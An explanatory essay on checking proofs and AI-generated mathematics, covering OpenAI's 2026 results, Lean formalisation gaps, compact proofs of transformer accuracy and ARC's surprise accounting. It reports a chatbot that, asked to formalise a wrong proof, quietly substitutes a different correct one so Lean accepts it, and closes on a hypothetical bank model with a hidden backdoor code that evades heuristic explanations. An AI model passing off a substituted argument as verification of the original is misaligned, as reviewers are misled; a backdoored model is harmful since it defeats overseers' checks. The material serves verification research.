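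Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture shows a limit of human refereeing. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids grocers make with oranges, which fill about 74% of it. The proof, which Hales announced in 1998, consisted of about 300 pages of text and a large body of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees. After several years they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations, and the journal published it in 2005.

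Hales had meanwhile started a project to formalise the proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. They used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, and translated one intermediate result between them by hand. Readers therefore have to compare the two versions of that result and judge the final statement, but they no longer have to check the calculations.

### Mathematics written by models in 2026

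In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about *n* points in the plane. He believed that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only very slightly faster than *n*. The model constructed sets of *n* points with at least *n*¹⁺ᵋ such pairs, for some fixed ε greater than zero.

This proof was short enough for people to check. As Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) describe in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to review it because he knew the number theory involved, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Nine mathematicians then published a simplified version of about four pages. In that version, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

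Even a four-page argument can be too hard for someone outside the field to check. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, writes that he lacks the background to assess the argument in detail. He also misunderstood the claim when he first heard it on a video call, and spent an evening believing that the model had *proved* the conjecture. A formal proof would not have prevented this, because he was mistaken about which statement the model had established.

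Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits and the reconstruction then takes time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + *t*. The first term is included because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. Like the restoration test for shortened explanations, this measure depends on the reader as well as the text.

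OpenAI's next large release was far too big for this kind of review. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems in the evaluation that produced them. A referee who spent one week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to read them all.

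The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

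By 29 November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. For those, the reader has only the manuscript, and the quality of the writing varies widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", and another mathematician could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

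Several mathematicians also suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself, and OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. If they are right, those results lack a safeguard that the Erdős problem had, because anyone could compare the model's claim with a question that people had been discussing since 1946. A question that the model invented may have no independent version to compare with the formal statement.

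### When the formal proof and the written one differ

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the model took 88 hours to find the proof, and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The result covers fluids driven by an outside force, not the unforced version that most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. Someone who reads only the headline could easily miss this difference.

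Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the release's written paper and Lean code also prove some intermediate results differently. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity by using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result uses five and is therefore weaker. In another, both the bound and the method differ. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code doesn't show that the written proof is right, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

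A much smaller example shows how this can happen. The claim is that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this product equals −1, but *p*(0) is 1. They asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof based on the true factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the result, although the argument it was meant to verify is wrong.

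This happens because a model can keep revising its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean has no access to the original text. If the original argument has a gap, the model can only succeed by replacing the argument with a different one. Similarly, a bank could have a formal proof that a loan refusal complies with its lending policy, but the written reasons it sends the applicant might still be false.

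Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone has to check that translation too. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their claim, like the hardness results for neural networks, is about the general problem, so people can still settle what a particular statement means.

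A committee of five physicists did this for OpenAI's next major claim. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a consistent mathematical theory. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. The Lean version has about a million lines, and at 20 seconds a line a person would need 231 days of nonstop work to go through it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee said on 10 November that it was satisfied, but did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

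The committee spent its time examining the theorem's statement. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

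The argument continued even after this. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* points out that, under the official description of the Millennium Prize problem, proving a weak form of existence does not count unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. It argues that OpenAI proved only this weak form, so its claim to have solved part of the prize problem is misleading. A follow-up post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, complains that the committee's assessments mostly just compare the Lean code with the written claims.

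The kernel cannot make that comparison. The comparison took five experts about two weeks for a single result, so a formal proof can remove nearly all of the reading and still leave far more than ten minutes of work. A bank's claim about its lending policy should be much easier to check, because the policy contains a handful of conditions that the reviewer already knows.

### Proving how accurate a model is

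ExpProof proves that a bank followed its stated explanation method, but proofs can also be about the model itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove a minimum accuracy for a trained network. They wanted to know whether understanding what procedure the network carries out makes the proof shorter. Trying to work out that procedure from the network's weights is called *mechanistic interpretability*.

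The study used 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, each trained from a different random starting point to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a program never overestimates the accuracy of any model of this type. The second is a record of running that program on the particular model's weights. The second part makes up nearly all the length, so the researchers measured length by the number of arithmetic operations. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

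| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations, about |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0% | None |
| Sub-cubic, simple version | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, improved version | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Brute force | 99.92% | 141 trillion |

The brute-force proof runs the model on every input, so it gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. The trivial proof shows only that accuracy cannot be below zero. The proofs between these extremes depend on how the model works. The model gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for every step up in size, so the largest number usually dominates. It then copies the number with the most weight.

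The *cubic* proof uses the model's way of combining its inputs, which is a weighted average. For example, with the input 50, 12, 7, 30, if the model is right on every sequence that ends in 30, has 50 as its largest number and contains at most one other value, either 12 or 7, it must also be right when 12 and 7 appear together. The program therefore only has to consider combinations of three different numbers, of which there are at most 64³ = 262,144. With some reuse of intermediate results, this cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

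The *sub-cubic* proofs save more work by finding the worst case for different parts of the model separately, which can make the guarantee far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes *y* to a score and another contributes 10 − *y*, with *y* between 0 and 10. The total is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. The improved version first separates out the variation the parts share, which doubles the guarantee for about the same work.

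Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the model. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually tighter when the simplified description was closer to the real model. A compact proof can therefore test an explanation of a model's internals. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof has to allow for the worst case, and the guarantee is weaker.

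A guarantee of 95.3% still allows errors on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs and doesn't identify which inputs those are. Like the average precision of a Merlin-Arthur classifier, it therefore guarantees little about any single decision.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes criteria for judging explanations of model internals and treats compact proofs as a way to assess both accuracy and simplicity. It cites later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Wu and colleagues applied the method to small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs took about a third as long as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The time savings were much smaller than for the four-number task, and these are still toy networks.

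### Why small errors add up

The main obstacle is the part of the network that nobody understands. In the four-number models, a table of numbers determines how much weight each input gets. One simple pattern accounts for nearly all of that table and is about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest changes very little.

But this table is the product of four others, and multiplying them takes time that the shortest proofs are meant to save. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

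Larger networks would make this worse. Suppose each layer of a network can distort a signal by up to 10%. In practice, many distortions may cancel out, but a proof has to cover the case where they all compound. In that case, the signal could grow by a factor of 97 over 48 layers (1.1⁴⁸). Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors in a real network don't build up like this. If so, there may be no short proof either, even when the network works well.

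### Explanations scored by surprise

ARC, which funded this work, concludes in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that proofs are too strict a standard for large networks. Proving that something has no hidden pattern is hard even in pure mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nearly everyone expects it.

ARC proposes *heuristic explanations*, in which one assumes there is no pattern unless someone has pointed one out. For π, this means treating the digits as random and estimating that a tenth of them are zeros. For a network, it means estimating the effect of the unexplained parts instead of assuming the worst. A heuristic explanation of the four-number models gave estimates much closer to their true accuracy than the guarantees from the proofs were.

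To compare such explanations, ARC counts *surprise* in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts the details of the explanation that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be given only the explanation. ARC's example is explaining why a circuit of logic gates with eight yes-or-no inputs outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations.

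| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs carries one bit of surprise, because it could have been "true" or "false". Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three-quarters of the time, so each "true" then carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits of surprise.

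The NOT gates add 15 bits for 15 pairs of connections, and the total barely changes. But together with the seven matching pairs of AND and OR gates, they show that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other. The last gate therefore computes "*A* or not *A*", which is always true, so no surprise remains.

This last explanation is also a proof. A reviewer who knows the relevant rule of logic could check its 23 details in under eight minutes, at 20 seconds each. Trying all 256 inputs at the same rate would take 85 minutes. The one-bit explanation takes only one check, but it predicts "true" 75% of the time, so it doesn't support the claim that the circuit always outputs "true".

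The scoring also allows for behaviour that has no neat explanation. If a network has memorised a list of facts, the list itself may be the explanation with the lowest total surprise. ARC would then accept the list, however long it is, so a low score doesn't mean a person can read the explanation in ten minutes.

ARC's heuristic estimates lack the guarantee of a compact proof, which never overstates a model's accuracy. An estimate can overstate it, and discovering another pattern can overturn the estimate. This matters most when someone has hidden the pattern on purpose. A bank's model might refuse everyone with low income and two missed payments unless the file contains a secret 40-digit code. No valid proof could show that the model refuses everyone in this group, because the code is an exception. But an explanation that treats the unexplained part of the model as noise could put the group's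 approval rate at practically zero, which is accurate for ordinary applicants, and miss the code completely.

ARC hopes to deal with such *backdoors* by building the explanation while the model is being trained, so that the explanation also accounts for whatever training put into the model. ARC is still designing the algorithms for this. Until they exist, a reviewer who accepts a heuristic explanation has to trust that somebody searched thoroughly for hidden patterns, and has no false-pass bound if the search missed one.
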